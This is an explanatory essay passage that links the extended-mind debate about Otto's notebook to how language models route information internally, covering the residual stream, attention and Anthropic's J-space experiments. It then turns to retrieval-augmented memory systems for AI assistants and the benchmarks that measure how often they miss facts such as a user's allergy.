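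Vold rejects both explanations. Computers already carry out more operations per second than brains, and light brings information to the eye faster than the brain can process it. The parts of a system can also run at different speeds, like the wheels of a wristwatch, as long as each does its job at the right time. A skilled driver's unconscious adjustments seem to need fast processing too. If speed kept consciousness in the head, it might keep much unconscious cognition there as well, which would be a problem for defenders of the extended mind.

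The objection about vision persuaded Chalmers to drop the appeal to bandwidth and keep only directness. Vold objects to that too, arguing that her eyes' access to the scene in front of her is no more direct than her access through her glasses. Chalmers replies that this compares two ways of reaching information in the environment, when the relevant comparison is with information already in the brain. On his view, even the naked eye gives only indirect access to the page.

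Vold also uses glasses to construct the twins Chalmers asked for. Olga and Twin Olga are short-sighted internal duplicates, but only Olga has her glasses on, so the world looks clear to her and blurred to her twin. The example is unconvincing because glasses change the image on the retina and, soon after, the activity in the brain. By the time the two women have different experiences, they are unlikely to be internal duplicates.

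### Stores and streams

Other defenders of extended consciousness start from perception. In *Do sensory substitution devices extend the conscious mind?*, Kiverstein describes a family of theories on which consciousness depends on the whole animal as it interacts with its environment. Noë's evidence for such a view includes devices that turn camera images into touches on a blind person's back or tongue. After practice, users report something like seeing, and they duck when someone throws a ball at them. They learn this only if they move the camera themselves. Clark answers that the movement may be needed to train the brain without being part of the later experience. In *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023) still maintain that the conscious mind extends.

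The camera, the glasses and the wine supply information continuously while the experience lasts, whereas the museum entry in Otto's notebook supplies nothing while the notebook is closed. So even if Noë is right about wine, it doesn't follow that Otto is conscious of an address he hasn't looked up.

Noë does have an argument that might cover information nobody has fetched. He grants that his comparison with online information seems to make unseen visual detail only potentially part of experience. But he answers that no part of experience is fully present, since whatever you attend to has further detail you haven't yet taken in. Clark finds this argument obscure and objects that the dispute is about actual experience. His objection seems fair, because being able to notice more about a shirt doesn't show that you had already experienced what you then notice.

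### An implant as fast as memory

Suppose Otto's doctors replace his notebook with an implant that holds the same entries. When he wonders where the museum is, his brain queries the implant, and the address comes to mind as quickly as it does for Inga, without his having to read it.

Vold describes a more ambitious device, the iCog. Doctors replace some failing neurons with silicon chips that do the same work, housed in a unit worn at the ear and wired to the brain. She argues that if the neurons were part of a conscious state because of their role, the chips are now part of it too. To remove doubts about speed or material, she adds a version that uses living neurons instead of chips and a long natural fibre instead of the wire. Chalmers accepts that circuits like this could extend consciousness, since they connect to the rest of the brain without going through perception. He excludes them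 only from the more controversial thesis about notebooks, which concerns things we use through perception and action.

Both therefore allow that something outside the skull could be part of the basis of consciousness. But the iCog might replace neurons that help produce an experience from moment to moment, whereas Otto's implant only returns information when queried. Before Otto wonders about the museum, he is in the same position as Inga. Nobody thinks she is conscious of the address before she recalls it, so by parity he isn't either.

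This case involves neither perception nor delay, yet the unretrieved address is still unconscious. Perception therefore can't be what kept the closed notebook's contents out of Otto's consciousness. In Chalmers's argument, perception instead explains why the page isn't part of the basis of experience even while Otto is reading it and is fully conscious of the address. Chalmers contrasts information in the brain with information in the environment, but Inga's unrecalled belief is in her brain and isn't conscious. For stored information, the relevant boundary is between the store and what the person's mind is already working with, which the two-step account captures better than the contrast between brain and environment.

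Delay is an even weaker reason to separate outside memory from memory in the head, because an outside process can be faster than the inner one it replaces. Clark and Chalmers cite a calculation by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that players of the computer game Tetris can rotate a shape by pressing a button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about 1,000 to rotate it in their heads. Clark's argument is about precise timing, which a quick reply doesn't guarantee. An implant could return an address within a tenth of a second and still take no part in activity that has to be synchronised to the millisecond.

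That leaves the need for a cue, which explains why the address had no effect until Otto or Inga wondered about the museum. But a cue can also select among contents that are already available. The tone in Sperling's letter experiment did this, if Chalmers is right that all the letters were directly available until reporting some destroyed access to the rest. Workspace theorists disagree with him. A test for tool-like access shouldn't settle that dispute by definition, so it needs a second condition besides the need for a cue.

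### A test for tool-like access

A consumer has tool-like access to a content if both of these conditions hold:

1. The content does not affect the consumer until the consumer requests it.
2. The reply then arrives as new input, which the consumer must take in and interpret, like any other news, before using it.

One can test the first condition by changing the record and seeing whether anything changes in the consumer before the next request. Twin Otto's case is in effect this experiment, since the 51st Street entry in his notebook makes no difference to him until he looks. One can test the second by blocking the channel through which the consumer receives news. In a dark room, Otto can't read his notebook to find out where the museum is, but Inga can still remember.

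| Case | Must the consumer request it? | Does it arrive as new input? | Tool-like access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An implant that displays text in his visual field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An implant that reactivates a memory directly | Yes | No | No |
| Inga's memory | Yes | No | No |
| A friend who tells Otto the address unasked | No | Yes | No |
| Sperling's letters | Only to select a row | No | No |

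The two implants may be equally fast, so the test doesn't measure speed. Clark and Chalmers would call the difference between them shallow, and they may well be right about belief. The second condition is also partly a matter of degree, because in workspace theory a recalled memory has to compete for entry to the workspace much as a new sight or sound does.

If direct availability is necessary for consciousness, content that a person has only tool-like access to is not conscious before she retrieves it. But content can also be unconscious before retrieval when the access isn't tool-like. Inga's memory fails the test for tool-like access, and she still wasn't conscious of the address until she recalled it.

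The test can also give different results for different consumers in the same system. Otto as a whole has to open the notebook and read, but once he has done so, his speech system can receive the address without retrieving it. Anyone who applies the test to a person or a program therefore has to specify the consumer.

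## Attention and the shared stream inside a language model

Inside a language model, the consumers of information are circuits, small groups of numerical operations that each do one job, such as tracking whether a bracket is still open or supplying the capital of a country. All the circuits at one place in the text share a running vector, which works rather like broadcast. Attention also brings them information from earlier in the text. This is a form of retrieval, but the model issues the queries automatically.

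### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

new stream = old stream + the layer's output

The stream contains little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and by the last layer it contains what the model needs to predict the next token. Because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, what layer 10 writes is usually still there at layer 40.

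Every later layer at that position receives the whole stream, so no circuit has to retrieve this information. But a circuit can receive information without using it. In a simplified stream of only two numbers, (3, 1), the first might measure how Spanish the text is and the second how full the current line is. A circuit that computes 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 receives both numbers, but its output depends only on the second.

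The stream also carries far more than workspace theorists think a workspace can hold, including information about spelling, grammar, line length and topic all at once. If a language model has anything like a workspace, it must be a small part of the stream's contents, one that many circuits use.

### Attention as an automatic query

Each position has its own stream, and attention moves information between positions. In each layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its stream. The model scores how well a position's query matches the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to that position's stream.

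Suppose a model has to complete "Tuesday's meeting was at three but has moved to four. It starts at". The query at the last position might match the key for "four" with a score of 2, "three" with 1 and "Tuesday" with 0. (We can ignore the other words.) To get the weights, the model raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the position receives:

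0.67 × value("four") + 0.24 × value("three") + 0.09 × value("Tuesday")

The result is mostly the new time, with some of the old time mixed in. If the score for "four" were 6, its weight would be above 0.99, and the result would be close to looking up a single entry. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel with different queries, so a position can retrieve several pieces of information at once.

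Attention counts as retrieval because a value stays at its own position until a matching query fetches it. Every head issues a query at every step, so retrieval never fails for lack of a query, but it still needs a cue. The query depends on what is already in the stream at the position issuing it, and if nothing there relates to the needed information, the head may match something else. Because the attention weights must add up to 1, the head returns a mixture of values even when none is relevant.

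This access is not tool-like by the test in the discussion of Otto's notebook, because the retrieved information is already in the model's internal code and later layers can use it without processing it as text.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example that uses both routes. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its circuits recall facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before the text has indicated that his sport will matter. These facts stay in the stream at that position, available to later positions. The position at "of" then retrieves the relevant fact, basketball, through attention.

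Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that attention can retrieve any earlier representation, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. They compare this storage to activity-silent memory, in which a stored item stays inactive until a signal reactivates it, but they expect language models to rely on such storage much more heavily than people do. However, a layer can retrieve only what an earlier layer computed, so a conclusion that first appears in layer 60 cannot reach layer 20 at a later position unless the model writes it out as text and processes that text as new input.

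### Networks with a workspace built in

Some engineers have designed networks around a workspace. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues gave a set of modules a few shared memory slots instead of letting every pair communicate directly. At each step, the modules compete to match queries from the slots, and only the few that match best can write to the slots. Every module then queries the slots and updates itself with the result.

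Goyal and colleagues call this last stage a broadcast, and it has much the same effect as one because all the modules draw on the same small set of contents at every step. Mechanically, though, each module retrieves its own input, and modules with different queries can take different mixtures from the same slots.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025) uses a controller that learns when to open the gates between the workspace and each module. To add 4 and 3, it can send the 4 through an add-one module three times, then send the result to an output module. The controller, rather than the sender or the consumer, starts each transfer, and it delivers the content only to the module that has to work on it next.

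### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace that had formed in Claude during training without anyone designing it. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran checks on other Claude models. They started with reportability, searching the residual stream for contents the model is ready to put into words.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what would happen if the stream at some layer changed very slightly. A small change at one position alters the final layer at that position and at later ones, and so alters how likely the model is to produce each token. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. The lens averages it over positions and over a thousand texts:

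J = average of (change in final stream ÷ small change in stream at this layer)

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say something from an effect specific to one context. Suppose a push in direction A raises the score for "Spanish" by 9 in one text and by 0 in nine others, while a push in direction B raises it by 3 in all ten. The average increases are 0.9 and 3, so the lens associates "Spanish" mainly with B. It finds one such direction, called a J-lens vector, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Applied to the stream at a given moment, the lens ranks words by how strongly the stream's content generally disposes the model to say them.

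Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the contents that a small number of these vectors can express. An older method, the logit lens, omits the correction J and treats every layer as if it used the same code as the final layer. It gives similar results in late layers but worse results in earlier ones.

The lens often finds words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the list showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively deeper layers.

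### Swapping one content for another

A word might appear in the J-space without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for use by replacing one J-lens vector in the stream with another at the same strength. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally produces "8". When they replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

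Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal) took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer (the number), which suggests that later circuits use the animal to find the number. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some of the vector for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Most of the model's representation of a concept lies outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues also compared the effects of swapping the parts inside and outside it. When they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, the J-space part of a concept accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in its representation. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. Even that 5 per cent disappeared when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

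The most informative swap used short Spanish passages that never named their language. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the token positions of the question and compared the results across several tasks.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
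| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held over eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, but it affected the answer only when the model had to report the language or reason from it. The swap did not apply to the passage, so attention could still fetch Spanish text from there, which may be how the continuation stayed in Spanish. But the model could have used the same text to name an author, and it still named a French one.

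In a second set of experiments, the routine information was the number of characters in a line, which a model needs to break lines at a consistent width. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When it had to give the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

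So the model can use a fact for one routine purpose without putting it in the J-space, and can put it there when a task calls for it. This resembles the way attention brings preconscious content into the human workspace. The resemblance to a late cue is weaker, because in a related test Gurnee and colleagues put the question before the passage, where it could change what the model computed while processing the text. A question after the passage could not alter the streams at earlier positions, so the model would have to retrieve what it needed by attention. Gurnee and colleagues have also not identified the mechanism that puts a fact into the J-space.

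### Removing the J-space

If the J-space serves reasoning in general, removing its contents should damage reasoning more than routine language. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Deleting them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets.

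Removing the J-space impaired arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise carry. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

Deleting the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It had the same effect on descriptions of another person's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The deletion therefore removed a way of writing about experience in general, so the result gives little reason to think the model had been reporting its own experiences.

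### How much the J-space holds

To estimate capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the stream from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until another improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically used about 25 vectors in the layers from about a third of the way up the stack to shortly before the output. These vectors never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

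Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When it processed a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words appeared within the first few items, including animals the list had not yet mentioned. The model apparently represented the category through its members. When the list changed to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few words.

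In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache note that the figure of 25 is well above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, but they think the true content may be a single overall "state of mind". Butlin and his co-authors warn that the count could also be too low, because the lens can name only concepts that have a single token and may miss others. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large they are. There is good evidence for some limit, although the number depends heavily on the method.

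### Heads that copy the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested for broadcast both within a position and between positions. Within a position, the main processing block of the next layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The directions in which single neurons write did not get this boost. Between positions, they scored each attention head on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors and how faithfully it preserves them, and called the top 1 per cent of heads "broadcast heads".

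Disabling these heads changed the J-space more than it changed the output. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words stayed in place, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers disabled the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent with random heads disabled.

Disabling the broadcast heads had a much larger effect on a test of introspection. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added a concept such as "lightning" to the stream at the positions of the user's message. The model usually reported the concept when it reached the point of naming what it had detected, but not before. Disabling the heads reduced the rate of such reports from 54 to 9 per cent.

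Despite their name, these heads work by retrieval. The implanted concept stays at the earlier positions, and a later position gets it through an automatic, matching query. The strength and faithfulness scores measure what a head would copy if it attended to a position, not how many positions attend there. If most later positions retrieved the same content, the effect would be hard to distinguish from a broadcast. "Retrieval" would be the better word if only the position that produced the report did so, and the delayed effect of "lightning" fits that case.

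### Replications and criticism

Anthropic studied its own models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect, and invited the three commentaries it published alongside the research. Dehaene and Naccache revised theirs during several rounds of discussion with the researchers, and they acknowledge Claude's help with a first draft. Tests on models that anyone can examine therefore matter more, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

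Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, ran such a test on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the researchers had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind. The layers formed bands, though less cleanly than in Claude. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated well. Tests of planning in poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda says this could be because his team made a mistake or because the model is weaker.

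Their result for two-step questions was ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept, whereas in Claude the intermediate swap worked better in the layers where it was expected to. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The model's representations of "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that it can reach "Paris" without first computing "France". He is still convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He takes no firm position on whether this memory is a global workspace.

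Others have begun to use the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has experiences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after one is rotated. That would make the J-space less likely to be peculiar to Claude, though a similar layout does not show that circuits use it in similar ways. In an informal forum post, Viswanath describes a model that reported concepts implanted inside the J-space but not those implanted outside it, even though the latter still influenced its behaviour.

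According to axrlab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the researchers weakened the definition of a workspace until little remained beyond what naturally accompanies reportability. He adds that the older logit lens finds much the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries between layers after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues concede most of the last two points. The first is more serious, but the experiments with character counts partly answer it. They show that the model can use a count to break lines without the contents the lens selects, but needs those contents to work out the count's first letter. We could not have learned this just from the fact that the lens selects contents by their connection with speech.

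### Whether wide influence is broadcast

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They see parallels with the human workspace in the J-space's small share of the model's activity, its wide connections and its role in deliberate but not routine tasks. They have reservations about how it works, because the brain's workspace, in their theory, has its own neurons with long fibres, while the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry everything else. The brain also uses feedback loops to keep a content active, and a language model has none within a single pass through its layers. They accept that successive layers and the repeated production of tokens might partly serve the same function.

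They also asked for evidence of ignition, so Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that replaced a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries. In early layers, the stream reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it represented one country or the other, switching sharply as the proportions changed. This looks like the all-or-nothing entry that the theory predicts, though the competition is between two readings of one word rather than among modules.

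They also suggested a test that involves retrieval. In a version of it for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Preliminary results suggest that deleting the J-space impairs performance when there is a gap but not when the two words are adjacent. This is surprising at first, because attention can reach back to "violin" across any gap. The J-space may supply the cue that makes the query match, as the broadcast did in He and Wu's small model, but nobody has tested this yet.

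Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the research strongly supports it. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what effects it has. They find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive, because the broadcast heads' scores are averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. The strongest is that the stream is the kind of global workspace the theory describes.

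Their main doubt about the strongest claim is that a language model may have no clear modules, only a great many overlapping circuits. In the theory, broadcast sends a content to all the modules, and even a computation that doesn't use the content takes place inside a module that received it. In a language model, some circuits respond to the J-space and others do not, so it is unclear what "all" would refer to. They also point out that the lens selects vectors for their effects on output, so we should expect those vectors to have large effects inside the model too, perhaps by many unrelated routes.

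In the experiment closest to a test of broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered correctly for China each time. Over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76, or in 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. The successes show that different circuits can use the same vector, but they don't show that many circuits use it at once, because each prompt contained only one question.

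Within a position, the residual stream carries everything it contains to every later layer, so the character count reaches the same circuits as "France" does, even when it is outside the J-space. If reaching those circuits were enough to count as broadcast, both would qualify. But the circuits for report and flexible reasoning can use "France" in the form it arrives in, while they apparently cannot use the character count until a task brings it into the J-space.

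## Retrieval-augmented memory

In retrieval-augmented memory, a program stores remarks from earlier conversations outside the language model and inserts the ones that seem relevant into the model's context window. Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she is allergic to tree nuts, and weeks later asks for a macaron recipe in a new conversation. The allergy should change the answer because macarons contain almond flour, but her remark is no longer in the context window. The program can retrieve it from the store and insert it before the model answers.

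*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a memory system that correctly named a user's allergy when asked directly and then recommended macarons.

### From a remark to the context window

The program first splits the conversation into pieces that it can store separately. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of doing this: keeping the raw text in chunks of three turns, having a language model extract separate facts, and having it summarise each session in a paragraph. The allergy can be lost at this stage if the summary leaves it out.

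A second program, the embedding model, then turns each piece into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It is trained so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The store keeps each vector with its text.

When the woman makes a new request, the program turns that into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

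similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The numbers in real vectors have no simple meanings, but a simplified example can use vectors of two numbers, the first for how medical a text is and the second for how much it concerns baking. The allergy note might be (4, 1) and the question "What am I allergic to?" (4, 0), which gives a similarity of 0.97. The macaron request might be (1, 4), and its similarity to the allergy note is only 0.47. A note that the woman prefers recipes in grams, at (0, 5), has a similarity of 0.97 to the macaron request.

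The program ranks the pieces by score and pastes the text of the best few, often five, into the context window with the request. The language model processes the stored text only after this step, and it may or may not use a given piece. The model has learned what macarons contain, but the program chose the pieces before the model could apply that knowledge to them.

### Three designs

Systems differ in what triggers the search. In the simplest design, the program automatically searches the store before every reply. In another, the search runs only when the model calls a search tool. A third design keeps a short profile of the user in the context window at all times instead of searching.

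| Design | Who starts the transfer | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Search before every reply | The program | The request resembles the stored fact |
| Search as a tool | The model | The model decides to search and words its query well |
| Profile always in context | The program, without a query | The program kept the fact when it last updated the profile |

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses the last two together. Its design is borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory. One section of the window, the working context, has a fixed size and holds key facts about the user. The model edits it through tool calls, and it is in the window whenever the model runs. Another section holds recent messages. When the window is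 about 70 per cent full, the program warns the model so that it can save anything important. When the window is full, the program replaces perhaps half of the messages with a summary.

The complete messages stay in a database called recall storage, and longer documents go into archival storage. The model can read either one only by calling a search function. When the woman asks for macarons, her remark is already in the model's input if it is in the working context, but the model has to search for it if it is only in recall storage.

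Packer and colleagues tested the search with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly with only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT and the full searchable history. However, each question referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, which gave the model a reason to search and a cue for the search.

According to Li and colleagues, a profile that stays in context is now a standard component of deployed assistants, and practical memory systems typically combine it with a searchable store. The choice of what goes into the profile is important because the assistant has to search for everything else.

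### Recency, importance and relevance

Similarity need not be the only basis for ranking. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated village, Smallville, with 25 inhabitants, each an agent that ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Every agent has a memory stream, a list in plain sentences of what it has observed, planned and concluded. To choose which entries go into the model's prompt, the program gives each one a score:

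score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency shrinks by 0.5 per cent for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. The language model rates the importance of each new entry as a whole number from 1 to 10. It rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking one's crush out on a date 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and a description of the current situation. The program rescales all three measures to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weights. It then puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

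Rescaling increases the effect of the slow decay. After two days without retrieval, an entry's recency has fallen only to about 0.79, but if that is the lowest value in the stream, rescaling turns it into 0. Because the decay restarts at each retrieval, frequently retrieved entries keep high recency scores, while the score of an entry that is never retrieved keeps falling.

Suppose the woman's assistant uses this rule, and three of its entries have the following rescaled values when she asks for macarons:

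| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she bought a saucepan this morning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| B: she is allergic to tree nuts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C: she prefers recipes in grams | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If the prompt has room for only one entry, the program inserts C, and she gets a recipe that lists the almond flour in grams. B, the entry about her allergy, is by far the most important, but the program leaves it out because the request did not resemble it. The program would have chosen B if its relevance had been above 0.5, if a recent mention of the allergy had raised its recency to a little over 0.4, or if the weight on importance had been above 1.5. In practice, prompts have room for more than one entry, but stores also hold many more entries like A and C.

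*UXAgent* (2025) describes simulated users that test websites. Each user's modules rank the same memory store, but with different weights. Modules for quick actions emphasise recency, and modules for slower reasoning emphasise relevance. If we double the emphasised weight for each module in the example, the quick module gets A, with a score of 2.3, and the slow module gets C, with 2.4, so neither gets B. Two consumers can therefore query one store at the same moment and retrieve different contents, whereas a broadcast would give both the same contents.

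### When the model does not search

In the formula for the office file, a consumer uses a fact only if it queries the file, finds the fact and applies it. Recent tests of memory systems have measured each step, though the figures for querying are the weakest.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that does not know its store contains a critical fact. Such an agent has no reason to call its search tool. *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports how often one agent searched further after automatically receiving the closest matches and judging whether they were sufficient. Over 200 randomly chosen questions, it called a tool that follows links between stored items in 10 per cent of cases and a keyword search in 23.5 per cent.

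These rates of use don't measure how often the agent should have searched but didn't. The first matches may have been enough in most of the other cases. But an agent that judges whether it has enough from what it has already retrieved can easily be wrong in a case like the macarons, where the request for a recipe and the note about grams fit together and nothing in them suggests that a third item is missing.

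Agents can also stop searching too soon. When Packer and colleagues had MemGPT answer questions from a database of Wikipedia articles, the article with the answer often ranked below the first dozen results. MemGPT could have kept paging through the results until it found the article, but it often stopped before reaching the end.

### When the search misses

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, combining their three ways of storing a conversation with three ways of searching it. Depending on the combination, the search failed to supply enough information for 11 to 46 per cent of the questions. The model had at least one relevant piece of information and still answered wrongly on only 4 to 8 per cent. The search method mattered more than the storage method. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent with keyword matching, 73.4 per cent with cosine similarity,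 and 77.2 per cent when a second model re-ranked the results of both.

Yuan and colleagues count a failure as one of retrieval even if the store never contained enough detail, so some of these errors occurred at the writing stage. *MemAudit* (2026) separates writing failures from retrieval failures by comparing the store's full contents with what the normal search returns. It finds that the search often misses evidence that is in the store. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system learned that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When the system was asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the search returned a vaguer note, that she writes them only during certain visits, and the model answered "Maybe".

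Li and colleagues tested the hardest kind of case, in which the fact and the request have nothing obvious in common. Each of their 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with an indirect request whose answer should change because of it. In one, the user has a cat and later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece (many lilies are poisonous to cats). They put each fact in the middle of a long history, with 38 sessions between it and the request. They also asked for each fact directly.

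| Arrangement | Correct on direct questions | Correct on indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is already in the context window | Not tested | 84.0% |
| Six memory systems that retrieve | 76.0–100.0% | 3.2–14.4% |
| Plain search of the stored conversation | 53.6–97.6% | 9.6–16.0% |
| Short file always in the context window | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The stores contained the facts, and GPT-5-mini could usually identify their importance once they were in its context window. But across the six memory systems, the decisive fact reached the window on at most 12 per cent of indirect requests. In that best case the search was automatic, so the chance of asking was 1. The formula therefore gives 1 × 0.12 × 0.84, or about 10 per cent, close to the system's score of 9.6 per cent. Other results fit the formula less well. One plain search found the fact on 6.4 per cent of requests, yet 16 per cent of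 the answers were acceptable, presumably because some included a general warning that would suit anyone.

These rates do not indicate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the request too closely, so the remaining tasks are hard for a similarity search. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, and the scoring did not penalise needless warnings. But the 68-point gap between having the fact in context and using the best retrieval method is too large for these problems to explain.

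More searching did not close the gap. One of the six systems could plan and run up to fifteen search steps, and it scored 4.8 per cent with one embedding model and 7.2 per cent with another. Li and colleagues explain that even a well-chosen query, such as "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?", does not resemble a note about a cat. Searching for whether the user has a cat would work, but the agent must already have considered cats to run that search. A more capable model might consider them more often, but it would still be guessing which of many dangers apply to this user.

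The file that did so much better had at most 200 lines, and GPT-5-mini rewrote it after each session. Because the whole file was in the context window before the request arrived, the model could connect the cat with the lilies itself. MemoryOS, one of the six retrieval systems, also keeps a profile in context, but it scored at most 14.4 per cent because its profile and searches together rarely supplied the decisive fact. As with the office announcements, the method depends on selecting the right information, and the program has to do this before anyone knows what the next request will be.

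### When the model has the fact and does not use it

Across the nine combinations that Yuan and colleagues tested, failures to use a relevant piece made up between 8 and 33 per cent of the wrong answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that 61 to 62 per cent of errors in three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Yuan and colleagues mainly asked for facts from a conversation, so a model with the right passage had little left to do. The tasks in *MemSyco-Bench* include memories that conflict with other evidence and sets of memories from which the model must pick the valid one.

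*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they have stored. In 400 tasks, an agent had to fill in the details of a tool call, such as which flight to book, from earlier conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100 for correct details, agents scored about 30.7 with the best search and about 53.8 when the experimenters supplied the right memories. Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But even with the right memories, the agents fell about 46 points short of a perfect score, so using a memory looks at least as difficult as finding it. The tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and newer models may do better.

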